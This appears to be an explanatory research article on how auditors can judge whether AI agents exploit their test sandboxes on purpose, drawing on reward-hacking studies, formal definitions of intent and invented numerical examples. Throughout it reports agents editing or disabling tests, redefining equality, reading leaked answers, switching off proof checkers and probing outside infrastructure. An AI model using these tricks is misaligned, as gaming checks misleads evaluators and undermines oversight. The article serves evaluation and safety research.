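# Auditing AI Models for Intent to Exploit Their Test Environments

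## What is reward hacking, and how is an AI agent tested in a sandbox?

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way that the task's designer did not intend and would not credit. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by scoring what they do, but researchers now also use it for systems being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that had to complete a half-written program so that it passed all of its unit tests (short pieces of code that each check one part of a program). Instead, the model added a few lines that made the testing software skip every test, so none could fail.

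The model in that example was an agent, a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, over many steps. AI companies, government institutes and independent groups test agents to find out what they can do, and the scores inform decisions about where to use the agents. A score that an agent gets by skipping the tests is worse than no score, because it looks like skill. In July 2026, agents in a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) places that attack in the same category as tampering with unit tests.

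### One run from start to finish

The language model inside an agent only reads and writes text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how the two work in a loop. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model writes a reply. If the reply contains a tool request, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the history of the run and sends the whole history back to the model. Otherwise, the harness takes the reply as the final answer and stops.

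A common test uses a real bug from a public software project. The evaluator takes a copy of the project from before its programmers fixed the bug and prepares instructions, which consist of the original bug report and perhaps some rules, such as a ban on changing the tests. The harness saves these instructions at the start of the transcript, the record of the run.

The copy goes into a sandbox, a closed computer environment where the agent is meant to stay while it works. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides free sandboxing software for Inspect, its framework for running tests. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the model's commands, so records are kept separately from where the commands run. How closed the sandbox is depends on which tools the model gets, how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs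 on, and what the agent can reach over the network. Gui used throwaway containers with no network connection, while other evaluators allow more access.

When the agent starts work, the model usually writes some reasoning before it acts, such as what might be causing the bug and which file to open. This is called its chain of thought. The model alone writes this text, and the harness copies it into the transcript if the developer lets the evaluator see it. Developers don't always allow this. AISI, for example, lacked full access to the reasoning of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, for its July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

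The model then makes a tool call, such as a command to run the tests. A program inside the sandbox produces the output, and the harness records both the command and the output in the transcript. Because the transcript combines text from different sources, a reader has to keep track of which source produced each line. The model's statement that the tests pass is much weaker evidence than output from the testing program showing that they pass.

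The surrounding system can also keep its own records, called environment logs, of things such as network traffic or file changes. The agent does not write these logs. Gomez used one of the simplest kinds. Her harness computed a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for each test file at the start and end of each run. If the two hashes differed, the file had changed, whatever the agent wrote about it. Evidence from outside the transcript can also be the first sign of a problem. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine cyber test. They investigated and found that agents had taken action against real people and organisations.

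The run ends when the model stops calling tools, and the submission is the changed files or answer the agent leaves behind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this the outcome and distinguishes it from the transcript. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

The last part is the scorer, the program or model that decides whether the attempt passes. For a bug fix, it typically runs tests that failed before the repair and should pass after it, and it may record only the word "pass". This kind of scorer checks the result, not how the agent reached it. Anthropic generally recommends grading this way because agents regularly find valid methods that the designers did not think of. However, an agent that reaches the same result by a bad method also passes.

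### How training can reward it

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scorer rates each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Designers who want working software cannot measure that directly, so they reward something they can measure, such as passing a set of tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\*(x, y) for what the designers want from an output y on a task x, r̃(x, y) for the reward they actually give, and Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y) for the gap between the two. A real fix and a disabled test can earn the same r̃ even though their r\* differs. Training uses only r̃, so it strengthens both kinds of behaviour, and if disabling the test is easier, it will appear in more of the high-scoring attempts. Gui describes how this can happen unintentionally, through careless preparation.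 Many training tasks use a public project restored to its state before a fix, and if the people preparing the task forget to clear the version history, a model can find the fix there. At OpenAI, two hacks spread through nearly all of one model's training environments before staff noticed them and closed the loopholes.

How often agents do this under test depends heavily on the model, the task and the method of counting. Every model in AISI's July 2026 study tried to cheat at least once, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman counted only successful cheating, using old test logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They found that agents had passed by switching off checks in the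 tests in 0.2% of the logs from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks. Both studies treat their figures as lower bounds. METR, a non-profit testing group, reported in its June 2025 post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 hacked 0.7% of runs on one large collection of tasks and every run on one task from another collection. METR suspects that part of the difference arose because o3 could read the entire scoring function in the tasks with more hacking.

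### The changed test file

Suppose an evaluator asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The project's tests are in the sandbox with the code, the agent can edit them, and the scorer will run those same files. The agent tries a fix, runs the tests and finds that one still fails. It then changes the expected result in the test file, reruns the tests and submits its work, and the scorer records a pass.

Some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) leave this possibility open on purpose. In Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025), each problem is a directory of four files: the problem statement, a solution file, the test cases and the script that runs them. The agent can view, edit and run all four. As a check, the designers hold back a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

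The transcript will show the edit and a file hash will confirm it, so what the agent did is not in doubt. Why it did so is another matter, and at least four explanations fit. (To write that an agent "thought" or "knew" something is to credit it with information that could steer its actions. Whether it is conscious is a separate question.)

An agent that edits a test may have thought the test was wrong. Tests and scorers do contain mistakes. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark before a researcher found faults in it, including a scorer that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Gomez ran eight models on nine programming problems from *EvilGenie* whose checkers rejected valid answers or relied on bad data, and agents edited a test file in 95 runs. In 70 of those runs,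 an independent check found the submitted solution correct. In 10, the solution was wrong but the edited checker passed it. The other 15 were either wrong answers that the scorer still caught or runs that Gomez could not judge. These proportions are weak evidence about test edits in general, because she picked the problems for their faults and two Gemini models made 85 of the 95 edits. Still, they make it hard to treat a changed test file as proof that the agent had no real solution.

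A correct solution doesn't show whether the agent was allowed to edit the file, and the agent may have misread its permissions. Sometimes there is little room for misreading. In 38 of Gomez's 95 runs, the instructions pointed to a written policy that banned such edits. But even explicit rules can be ambiguous. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, includes a run in which the agent acknowledged a ban on modifying tests and then created a new file in the test directory. This could be evasion or a literal reading of "modify". METR met a similar problem on a task that allowed only a few programming operations. Models often used forbidden ones, and METR could not tell whether they were breaking the rule to get a higher score or had lost track of it.

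A model could also make the same edit out of habit from training, without any view about the test or the rules. METR points out that its tests give the model no reward, so cheating on them is probably a habit carried over from training environments that did. Some of METR's observations are hard to explain otherwise. On one set of programming-contest tasks, the agent often assumed that its environment contained the answers and wrote code to read them, when there were none. Gui saw similar behaviour in a sandbox from which he had removed every trace of the later fixes. Nearly every model searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems. He concludes that the models had learned a shortcut, which seems plausible to me, but he inferred this from their behaviour and did not observe their training.

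The remaining possibility is that the agent wanted to pass and knew the change was not allowed. After o3 planned a hack for one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably judged that its hacks matched what the user wanted. AISI found runs in which a model questioned in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took the action.

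More than one of these explanations can be true of the same run. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) rewrote the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task, and told agents in capital letters not to modify the tests. Despite this instruction, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed one of the altered tests and added a comment correctly explaining why the original line could not hold in Python. The edit and the comment do not show whether the model had lost track of the instruction, overrode it, or did what training had made likely.

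### Why the explanation matters

The agent's motive matters least for the score. Hamin and Edelman count a run as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. The background page that NIST, the US standards agency, published with their work states that a valid measurement depends on the evaluator's intent. If the bug is still there, the pass has to be removed, whether or not the agent meant harm. A faulty test can also mean that the original "fail" was wrong. Gomez corrected her solve rates by removing confirmed hacks and crediting sound solutions that the broken checkers had rejected. Without such corrections, a comparison between models can put the one that follows instructions at a disadvantage. Anthropic mentions METR tasks whose instructions were to reach a certain score, while the scorer required agents to exceed it, so models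 that ignored the stated target did better.

The repair depends much more on the cause. A faulty test needs fixing. If agents misread their permissions, the evaluator can state the rule and lock the file. Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding tests or making them read-only where possible. Locking worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. If the hacking is a trained habit, the training environments may need to change, since instructions alone can fail. On one task, o3 still planned to hack in most runs after METR told it, in several wordings, not to cheat. METR also warns that punishing every detected hack could teach a model to hack in ways the detector misses, and prefers to close the loophole in the scorer.

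The reason an agent cheated matters most when judging risk. One edited test file does little harm, and METR described the cheating it had seen by mid-2025 as fairly benign, because agents did it openly and the resulting code failed in obvious ways. The concern is what the same agent would do with wider access. An agent that misread its permissions should comply once someone states them clearly, but one that knowingly broke a rule might do so again. The risk from a trained habit is harder to judge, because the habit might appear only in settings that resemble training, or it might spread to others. In one of AISI's cyber tests, a set-up mistake made the task impossible, and the model kept trying until it was running code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's own test infrastructure. AISI calls such behaviour cheating, without necessarily implying that the model intended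 to deceive.

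## What would count as exploiting the sandbox on purpose?

An auditor who says that an agent changed a test file on purpose could mean several things, and each needs its own evidence:

- The agent noticed that it could pass by editing the test.
- It knew that the evaluator did not intend or allow this.
- It made the edit for the sake of the pass.
- It weighed the edit against alternatives, such as more work on the bug or a note that the test looked wrong.
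- It hid what it had done.

Each of these can be true when the next is false. An agent may notice that the file is editable and assume that repairing tests is part of the job, as it often is for human programmers. It may know that edits are banned and still make one for a reason unrelated to the score, for example by running a tool that reformats every file in the project. It may edit the file to get a pass without weighing its options, if training has made such edits a habit. And an agent that has compared its options carefully may still report the edit in full.

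Auditors can easily read concealment into a transcript when there was none. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique written at AISI, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which a model played an assistant at a fictional car company and wrote favourable comments on request. When an audit later asked about unethical requests, the model did not mention this one, and the experimenters called the omission spontaneous deception. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the model may never have classed the request as unethical. They define deception as giving false information while privately keeping an accurate picture. A final message that reports passing tests and leaves out the edit is misleading, but it doesn't show whether the agent meant to mislead.

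Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, which is conditioned deception. A poker player's bluff is tactical deception, because the player makes it for its effect on another person's beliefs. If the dog keeps whining even when its owner is plainly sceptical, conditioning becomes the likelier explanation for its behaviour.

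The same doubt arises with trained models. Smith and colleagues describe one that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model began to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. This could be deliberate concealment or a reflex, and Smith and colleagues expect it is a reflex because the training was so narrow. An agent could likewise learn not to mention in its reports that it edited tests, without any beliefs about who reads them.

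In an audit, it seems best to say that an agent exploited the sandbox on purpose if it knew an edit was illegitimate and made it in order to pass. The agent need not have deliberated or hidden anything, although either would make the finding more serious. If it made the edit to pass but believed such edits were allowed, it deliberately took a shortcut but did not knowingly cheat.

### Two definitions of acting for a result

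Of the five findings, acting in order to pass the test most needs a definition. Two papers give definitions precise enough to use in calculations, and both depend on whether the agent would still act if it were going to get the result anyway.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an agent by its beliefs and preferences. The beliefs are a probability for each causal situation the agent considers possible, and the preferences are a utility for each complete outcome, a number for how much the agent values it. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

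On this account, an agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to turn out better. This excludes events such as an epileptic seizure. If someone acts with a gun to his head, whether he intended the action depends on whether the modeller counts refusal as an available action. An agent given an impossible task faces similar but much milder pressure, and it can usually stop or report the problem, so its edit still counts as intended.

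For results, let a be the action, O the features of the world in question, and REF(a) a reference set of other actions to compare with a. The agent intends to affect O by doing a if there is a set O′, containing O, for which

E[u(a)] ≤ max E[u(a′, with O′ as a would leave it)], where a′ ranges over REF(a),

and no smaller part of O′ satisfies the same inequality. In words, once the agent is sure of getting O′ as a would leave it, some other action is at least as good, so it has no further reason to prefer a. The requirement that O′ contain nothing superfluous keeps side effects out.

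The agent intends a particular value of O only if it also thinks that value is possible and expects no other possible value to be better. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) applies the idea directly to outcomes. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still set the fire, so he foresaw the loss of the car but did not intend it.

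Lawyers call this direct intent, and they also recognise a broader, indirect intent that covers almost certain side effects. An agent that edits a test to pass it may know that the score will mislead the evaluator. If it cares only about passing, then, as with Alice's car, it foresees the evaluator's false belief but does not directly intend it.

Sometimes no single outcome is enough to explain an action. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would not give if she got only one of the three. Ward and colleagues therefore let a set of outcomes explain an action together, and they count each outcome in the set as intended. Alice also starts to receive the charity's newsletter, but that outcome is not in the set, so it does not count as intended.

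Ward and colleagues also tie intent to circumstances in which the action makes a difference. If the scorer crashes and records a pass for every submission, the agent may have wanted a pass, but its edit did not cause this one. They find that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition can go wrong in such cases. They imagine a program that recommends videos and does best when a viewer falls asleep with the app running, which the program cannot influence. Because the 2018 definition ties intention to the best possible outcome, it counts the sleeping viewer as the intended result and leaves out the ordinary viewing for which the program chose the videos.

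In both papers, intention depends on what the agent believes about the world. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him in this way. Intent also does not require success. An agent that edits a visible test to pass, without knowing that the scorer uses a separate copy, still intended to pass.

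An agent also intends the necessary steps towards its goal. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to stay switched on to fetch coffee, so it resists attempts to switch it off. The robot intends to resist because doing so lets it fetch the coffee. Similarly, if an agent intends to edit a test and has to remove a file lock first, it also intends to remove the lock.

### The test-file example in numbers

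This example uses invented numbers. Suppose an agent values a pass at 1, subtracts the effort required, and cares about nothing else. Editing the test takes 0.05 units of effort and leads to a pass 95% of the time, so it is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Honest work takes 0.20 units and leads to a pass 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Doing nothing is worth 0. The agent edits the test because that option has the highest value.

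Now suppose it is certain to pass whatever it does. Editing is worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, honest work 0.80 and doing nothing 1.00. The agent would rather do nothing, so it made the edit for the pass. (Under the exact 2018 definition, doing nothing gets the same 95% chance of a pass that editing had. The comparison is then 0.90 for editing against 0.95 for doing nothing, and the verdict is the same.)

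A second agent makes the same edit with a different intention. It believes the test is wrong and values a correct test at 0.20. Even when it is certain to pass without editing, it edits, because editing is worth 1.15 and doing nothing is worth 1.00.

The second agent intends both the pass and the correct test, and it would stop only if it were sure of getting both anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which a man plants a bomb to kill two people and either death would be reason enough for him. He intends both deaths, even though he would still go ahead if one of the two were certain to die anyway.

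A third agent might care only about whether the test is correct. To distinguish it from the second agent, the auditor needs a different guarantee, which is that someone will correct the test after the run anyway. In this table, the first number in each pair is the value of editing and the second is the value of doing nothing.

| What the agent values | No guarantee | Certain pass | Certain correction | Both certain |
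|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pass | Edits (0.90, 0) | Stops (0.95, 1.00) | Edits (0.90, 0) | Stops (0.95, 1.00) |
| A pass and a correct test | Edits (1.10, 0) | Edits (1.15, 1.00) | Edits (1.10, 0.20) | Stops (1.15, 1.20) |
| A correct test | Edits (0.15, 0) | Edits (0.15, 0) | Stops (0.15, 0.20) | Stops (0.15, 0.20) |

The answer also depends on what the auditor compares the edit with. Compared with doing nothing, the first agent edited only to pass. But if the alternative is honest work, the agent intended both to pass and to save effort. Even if honest work had the same 95% chance of passing, it would be worth only 0.75, because it takes more effort. It would match the 0.90 for editing only if it also took as little effort.

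Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example, in which a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. They suggest comparing against the default action or what society regards as the moral choice. For an audit, honest work is a natural comparison because it is what the evaluator asked for.

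Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome also depends on which events the auditor treats as separate. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before it can kill five others. If the causal model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person intended only the collision, but if one variable covers both, the person intended the death too. An auditor could make the same error by treating "the scorer records a pass" and "the evaluator believes the bug is fixed" as one event. Every agent that made an edit to get the pass would then seem to have intended to mislead someone.

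### When nobody knows what the agent values

Real agents have no list of utilities we can consult, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition, under which an agent intended an outcome if it would change its behaviour were that outcome guaranteed whatever it did. As in their other definitions, a minimality condition excludes side effects. They prove that this definition agrees with the one based on beliefs and utilities if the agent always finds the best policy when its environment changes, and changes policy only when the new one is strictly better. They argue that GPT-4 comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but concede that it is unclear how far language models meet them.

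In one of their trials, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the extra sentence may have made the model recognize what the text was about, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. An evaluator who tells a coding agent that it will pass regardless could run into the same problem, because the agent may take the message as a sign that the task is unusual.

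The test also handles trained habits poorly. Suppose an agent rewrites every failing test by reflex. If the evaluator promises a pass but leaves the test failing, the agent will keep editing, just like an agent that wants a correct test. If the evaluator guarantees the pass by making the test succeed, nothing triggers the reflex and the agent stops, just like an agent that wants the pass. Changing one condition therefore can't distinguish a habit from either goal. Smith and colleagues recommend using a range of closely related scenarios that manipulate what the model believes, which controlled reruns are meant to provide.

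### Objections to attributing intent

Summerfield and colleagues think researchers attribute intentions to AI systems too readily. They compare work on scheming (the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and such moments persuaded many people that apes could combine words. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

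They see similar faults in research on scheming: reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and descriptions of mental states that the results don't support. One of their examples, which is close to sandbox exploitation, is a study of models playing chess against a strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the stored position in 74% of games, and they accept that o3 often hacked. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though such moves could simply have been bad.

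Repetition helps with this problem. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One wrong call could be a mistake, and only a pattern would suggest cheating. But experiments still need a control. When experimenters instruct a model to underperform and it does, they have not ruled out that it was following instructions. The same doubt would arise if an agent edited a test after being told to pass at all costs.

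An auditor can accept these criticisms, which are about method. Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible, and they praise an experiment that tested whether models fake compliance, because it compared two closely matched conditions. A single transcript can still show that an agent is able to exploit a scorer, but it doesn't show how often the agent would do so and is weak evidence of why.

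Another objection is that a language model has no settled identity that could hold an intention. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly. The performance is little evidence of what the actor wants or how he behaves off stage. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) takes this view furthest, describing a dialogue agent as "role-play all the way down". On this view, a stubborn bug and an unprotected scorer might prompt the model to play a cunning hacker.

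This objection is weaker for agents that use tools, because the test file changes whether or not the model is role-playing. The same paper concedes that once role-play has real effects, the difference between playing at acting for oneself and really doing so looks "a little moot". If the character that a model plays in coding tasks reliably edits tests in order to pass, an auditor can attribute the purpose to that character, the same one users will meet in similar work. According to *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), the role-play framing allows writers to use human-like terms "with a degree of impunity". But this framing also limits the finding, because the same model may play a different character under another prompt.

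The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a more general reply in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He argued that people can sometimes explain and predict a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, an approach he called the intentional stance. An observer assumes that the system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

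In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett later contrasted two views of what such ascriptions mean. He wrote that for a realist, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside a person, while for an interpretationist it is more like having style or talent. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper, quotes his conclusion that a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

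Summerfield and colleagues use "intentional stance" for a source of error, the human tendency to see beliefs and desires in anything that acts a little like a person. The two uses are compatible if the stance is adopted only when it makes predictions that could fail. Saying that an agent is trying to get a passing result implies that it will look for another route if the evaluator locks the test file, and stop trying once the pass is certain. An agent with only a fixed routine of editing failing tests wouldn't be expected to look for another route. Dennett argues that beliefs and desires describe patterns that persist through many variations in physical detail. An agent that gets the pass by several unrelated routes would show such a pattern.

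This reply allows auditors to talk about intent, but it does not settle whether the model contains an intention they could find. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's sketch of a view that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although talk of them is "practically indispensable". If intent is only a pattern in behaviour, a search of the model's internal activity may find no single thing that corresponds to it.

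Two attributions can also predict the same behaviour in every test run so far. Smith and colleagues think that claims about the beliefs and goals of current language models are difficult to establish at best and "in the worst case possibly underdetermined". A realist would say that one of the attributions is true, but that we don't yet have the evidence to tell which. An interpretationist might say that there is nothing more to discover until the agent behaves differently in some new situation. An auditor faces the same practical difficulty on both views, because that situation may first arise outside the sandbox.

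## What can actions and environment logs prove on their own?

If the developer keeps the agent's reasoning private, an auditor may have only the tool calls in the transcript and the logs of the surrounding system. If complete and unaltered, these records can prove which files the agent opened or changed, which hosts it contacted, and in what order.

Logs can distinguish runs that get the same score. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must work out which telecom billing records belong to the same customer. One agent wrote a program that grouped the records. Another found a public copy of the task online, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Both passed, and a record of the download shows where the second agent got its groupings, which the file it submitted does not.

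Logs can also show whether an action affected the score. In a theorem-proving task from the same study, an agent tried to edit cached build files and gave up. It then switched off part of the proof checker and submitted an invalid proof, which passed. The transcript contains both attempts, but the record of what reached the scorer shows that only switching off part of the checker affected the score.

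*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) uses records like these to classify runs. It detects tampering by checking whether the hash of the evaluation script has changed and whether the reported score disagrees with one from a trusted copy. A log of file access shows whether the agent opened test data or leaked answers. Blocked attempts have their own category, as do runs in which the scores disagree but nothing else points to tampering or leakage. This way, a mismatch alone is not treated as cheating.

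It is hard to measure how much the surrounding records add to a transcript. Zheng and colleagues tested a system that combines infrastructure records with language models that judge, for example, the content of submitted files. It reached a verdict on 126 of 144 runs and was right about 121 of them (96%). Many of these runs were replays of known exploits or reference solutions, so ordinary runs may be harder to judge. A language model that saw only the task, the transcript and the result was right on 36% of a different sample of 40 runs, worse than guessing. The samples differ too much to show how much the records helped, but the transcript was plainly not enough for the second detector.

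Even the 96% figure measures only what the agent did. The download record doesn't show whether the agent in the billing task thought a public file was fair to use. Zheng and colleagues recorded which feature of the task each exploit relied on, and they describe this label as "not an inference about hidden motivation".

Sometimes the records show that the agent was wrong about its environment. In 43% of the exploits that Zheng and colleagues examined, the feature the agent tried to exploit fit none of their categories. In roughly half of those cases, the agent was relying on something about its workspace that the scorer didn't use. It is unclear whether an attempt that could never have worked should count as cheating.

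### METR's study of o3

In a June 2025 study, METR tested OpenAI's o3 on HCAST, a large collection of mostly software tasks, and RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program instead searched the running scorer for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled a step that the scorer needed for accurate timing. In another task, o3 redefined the "equals" operation so that any answer would match. METR saw similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It is hard to see how an agent could write either of o3's programs by accident, though it might still have thought that the task allowed it.

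METR found these runs in two ways. On RE-Bench, it looked for implausibly high scores, then read every o3 run in the three groups of tasks where it had found hacks. Reading every run revealed far more cases, because many hacking attempts had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. Many HCAST tasks are pass or fail, so a hacked pass gets the same score as a legitimate one. On HCAST, METR therefore asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to read o3's output, flag suspected cheating and estimate how likely it was that the cheating was intentional.

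Both methods raised many false alarms, so METR reviewed the flagged runs by hand. It also compared the methods on a set of runs by an older Claude model. Both found two of the same hacks, only the monitor found another two, and only the score check found one more. METR therefore thinks its hacking rates may be significant underestimates.

o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST and about 30% on RE-Bench, more than 43 times as often. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, used a task where the agent must speed up a program that trains a model while keeping the resulting weights almost the same. The shortcut is to copy the finished weights and skip the training. A language-model judge flagged all ten of o3's runs, and the hacking continued after the author added a sentence that ruled out copying.

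People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. This suggests that most people understood what the tasks required. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

METR asked o3 about one of its plans ten times, and o3 answered "no" each time. This shows that o3 could recognise the hack, but not that it had recognised it when it made the plan, since the question may have prompted the judgement. Asking ten times helps only a little, because all ten answers came from one model judging one plan.

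The programming-contest runs in which the agent looked for answers that did not exist were harder to classify. METR counted them as reward hacking because they looked like a habit from training. But since there were no answers, METR was not sure that trying to read them was cheating. If the agent believed that the evaluator had supplied the solutions for its use, it was confused rather than dishonest.

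I think it is reasonable either to count these runs or to leave them out, depending on the aim of the audit. Counting them makes sense when looking for bad habits from training. But they are weak evidence that the agent knowingly broke a rule, because the log of attempted file reads would be the same whether or not it knew.

### How the rule changes the count

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied agents in which one model proposes several actions at each step and another picks one, in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*. This raised the scores. To check that the improvement didn't come from cheating, they had a language-model judge examine all 2,300 passing attempts on a set of command-line tasks.

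They started with a tampering check from Harbor, a framework for running such tests. It checks for edits to the tests, writes to the file that holds the score, and copying from the reference solution. They used a wider version by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, which also checks for answers that the agent fetched from outside the environment, such as published solutions.

The wider check flagged 17 attempts, or 0.74%. Four of these had fetched answers from outside, so a check for tampering alone would have flagged at most 13, or 0.57%, based on the same actions. Bhandari and colleagues ran only the wider check, so the number that meet the narrower rule could be below 13. In three of the 13, for example, the agent restored a corrected file from the project's version history, which doesn't clearly fit Harbor's description of tampering.

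Evaluators also disagree about whether to count failed attempts. Bhandari and colleagues ignored attempts that did not pass, since these earn no reward, and told their judge that a failed search for an answer "is not itself an answer". The failed searches that METR reported would not count under that rule. Zheng and colleagues count any attempt to use a forbidden route, whether or not it works.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule for reward hacking that doesn't require intent. Its agents build models that predict a value from a table of data, and the models are scored on a public test set. In one task, rows from the same source, such as one user or device, appear in both the training data and the public test. A model can then do well on the public test by looking up the usual value for each source instead of learning to predict it, but it does badly on new sources.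 A run counts as reward hacking if the submitted model has this flaw, whether the agent exploited the overlap deliberately or the flaw arose through ordinary optimisation. Under this rule, 57.1% of the judges' verdicts across seven agents were reward hacking.

But it misses some clear breaches of the instructions. In another task, the labels are coin flips, so there is nothing to learn. The instructions allowed agents to use the test labels only through the scoring program, but agents often read them directly and used them to compare models. The judges did not count this as reward hacking if the submitted model contained no leaked labels and did about as well as chance on new data. Only 16.3% of the verdicts on this task were reward hacking.

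The rule suits Prasad and colleagues, who want to know whether a reported improvement is real. It would be a poor choice for an audit of intent, because it counts honest modelling errors and may not count the use of forbidden labels.

### An example with invented numbers

If the log shows an act that meets the auditor's chosen rule, the probability that the agent did it on purpose depends on how common deliberate gaming is and how often a mistaken agent would do the same thing.

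Take 1,000 runs in which the agent could edit a test. In 100 of them (10%), the agent is prepared to game the test deliberately, and it makes the edit 80% of the time. In the other 900, the agent would edit the test only by mistake, which happens 10% of the time. That gives 80 deliberate edits and 90 mistaken ones, so the probability that any one edit was deliberate is

80 / (80 + 90) ≈ 47%.

The edit has raised the probability from 10% to 47%. That is a large change, but a mistake is still slightly more likely.

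Suppose each of these agents gets an identical second opportunity. Of the 80 that edited deliberately, 64 do so again. If mistakes are independent, as lapses of attention might be, 9 of the 90 mistaken agents repeat theirs. The probability of deliberate gaming after two edits is then 64 / (64 + 9), or about 88%.

But the mistake may come from a lasting false belief, for example that repairing tests is part of the job. In that case, all 90 mistaken agents will edit again at the second opportunity. If all 80 deliberate agents also repeat the edit, the probability that an edit was deliberate stays at 47%, and further repeats by all of them would not change it.

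After one edit, the odds of deliberate gaming are 80 to 90. In general, if the agent repeats the act, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the chance that a deliberate agent would repeat it and divided by the chance that a mistaken agent would.

| What causes the mistakes | Deliberate agents that repeat | Mistaken agents that repeat | Probability of deliberate gaming after two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
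| Independent slips | 80% | 10% | 88% |
| Slips in half the cases, a lasting belief in the rest | 80% | 55% | 56% |
| A lasting belief | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| A lasting belief | 80% | 100% | 42% |

In the bottom row, repetition is slight evidence against deliberate gaming, because a mistaken agent is more consistent than one that games the test only some of the time.

### Does repetition show intent?

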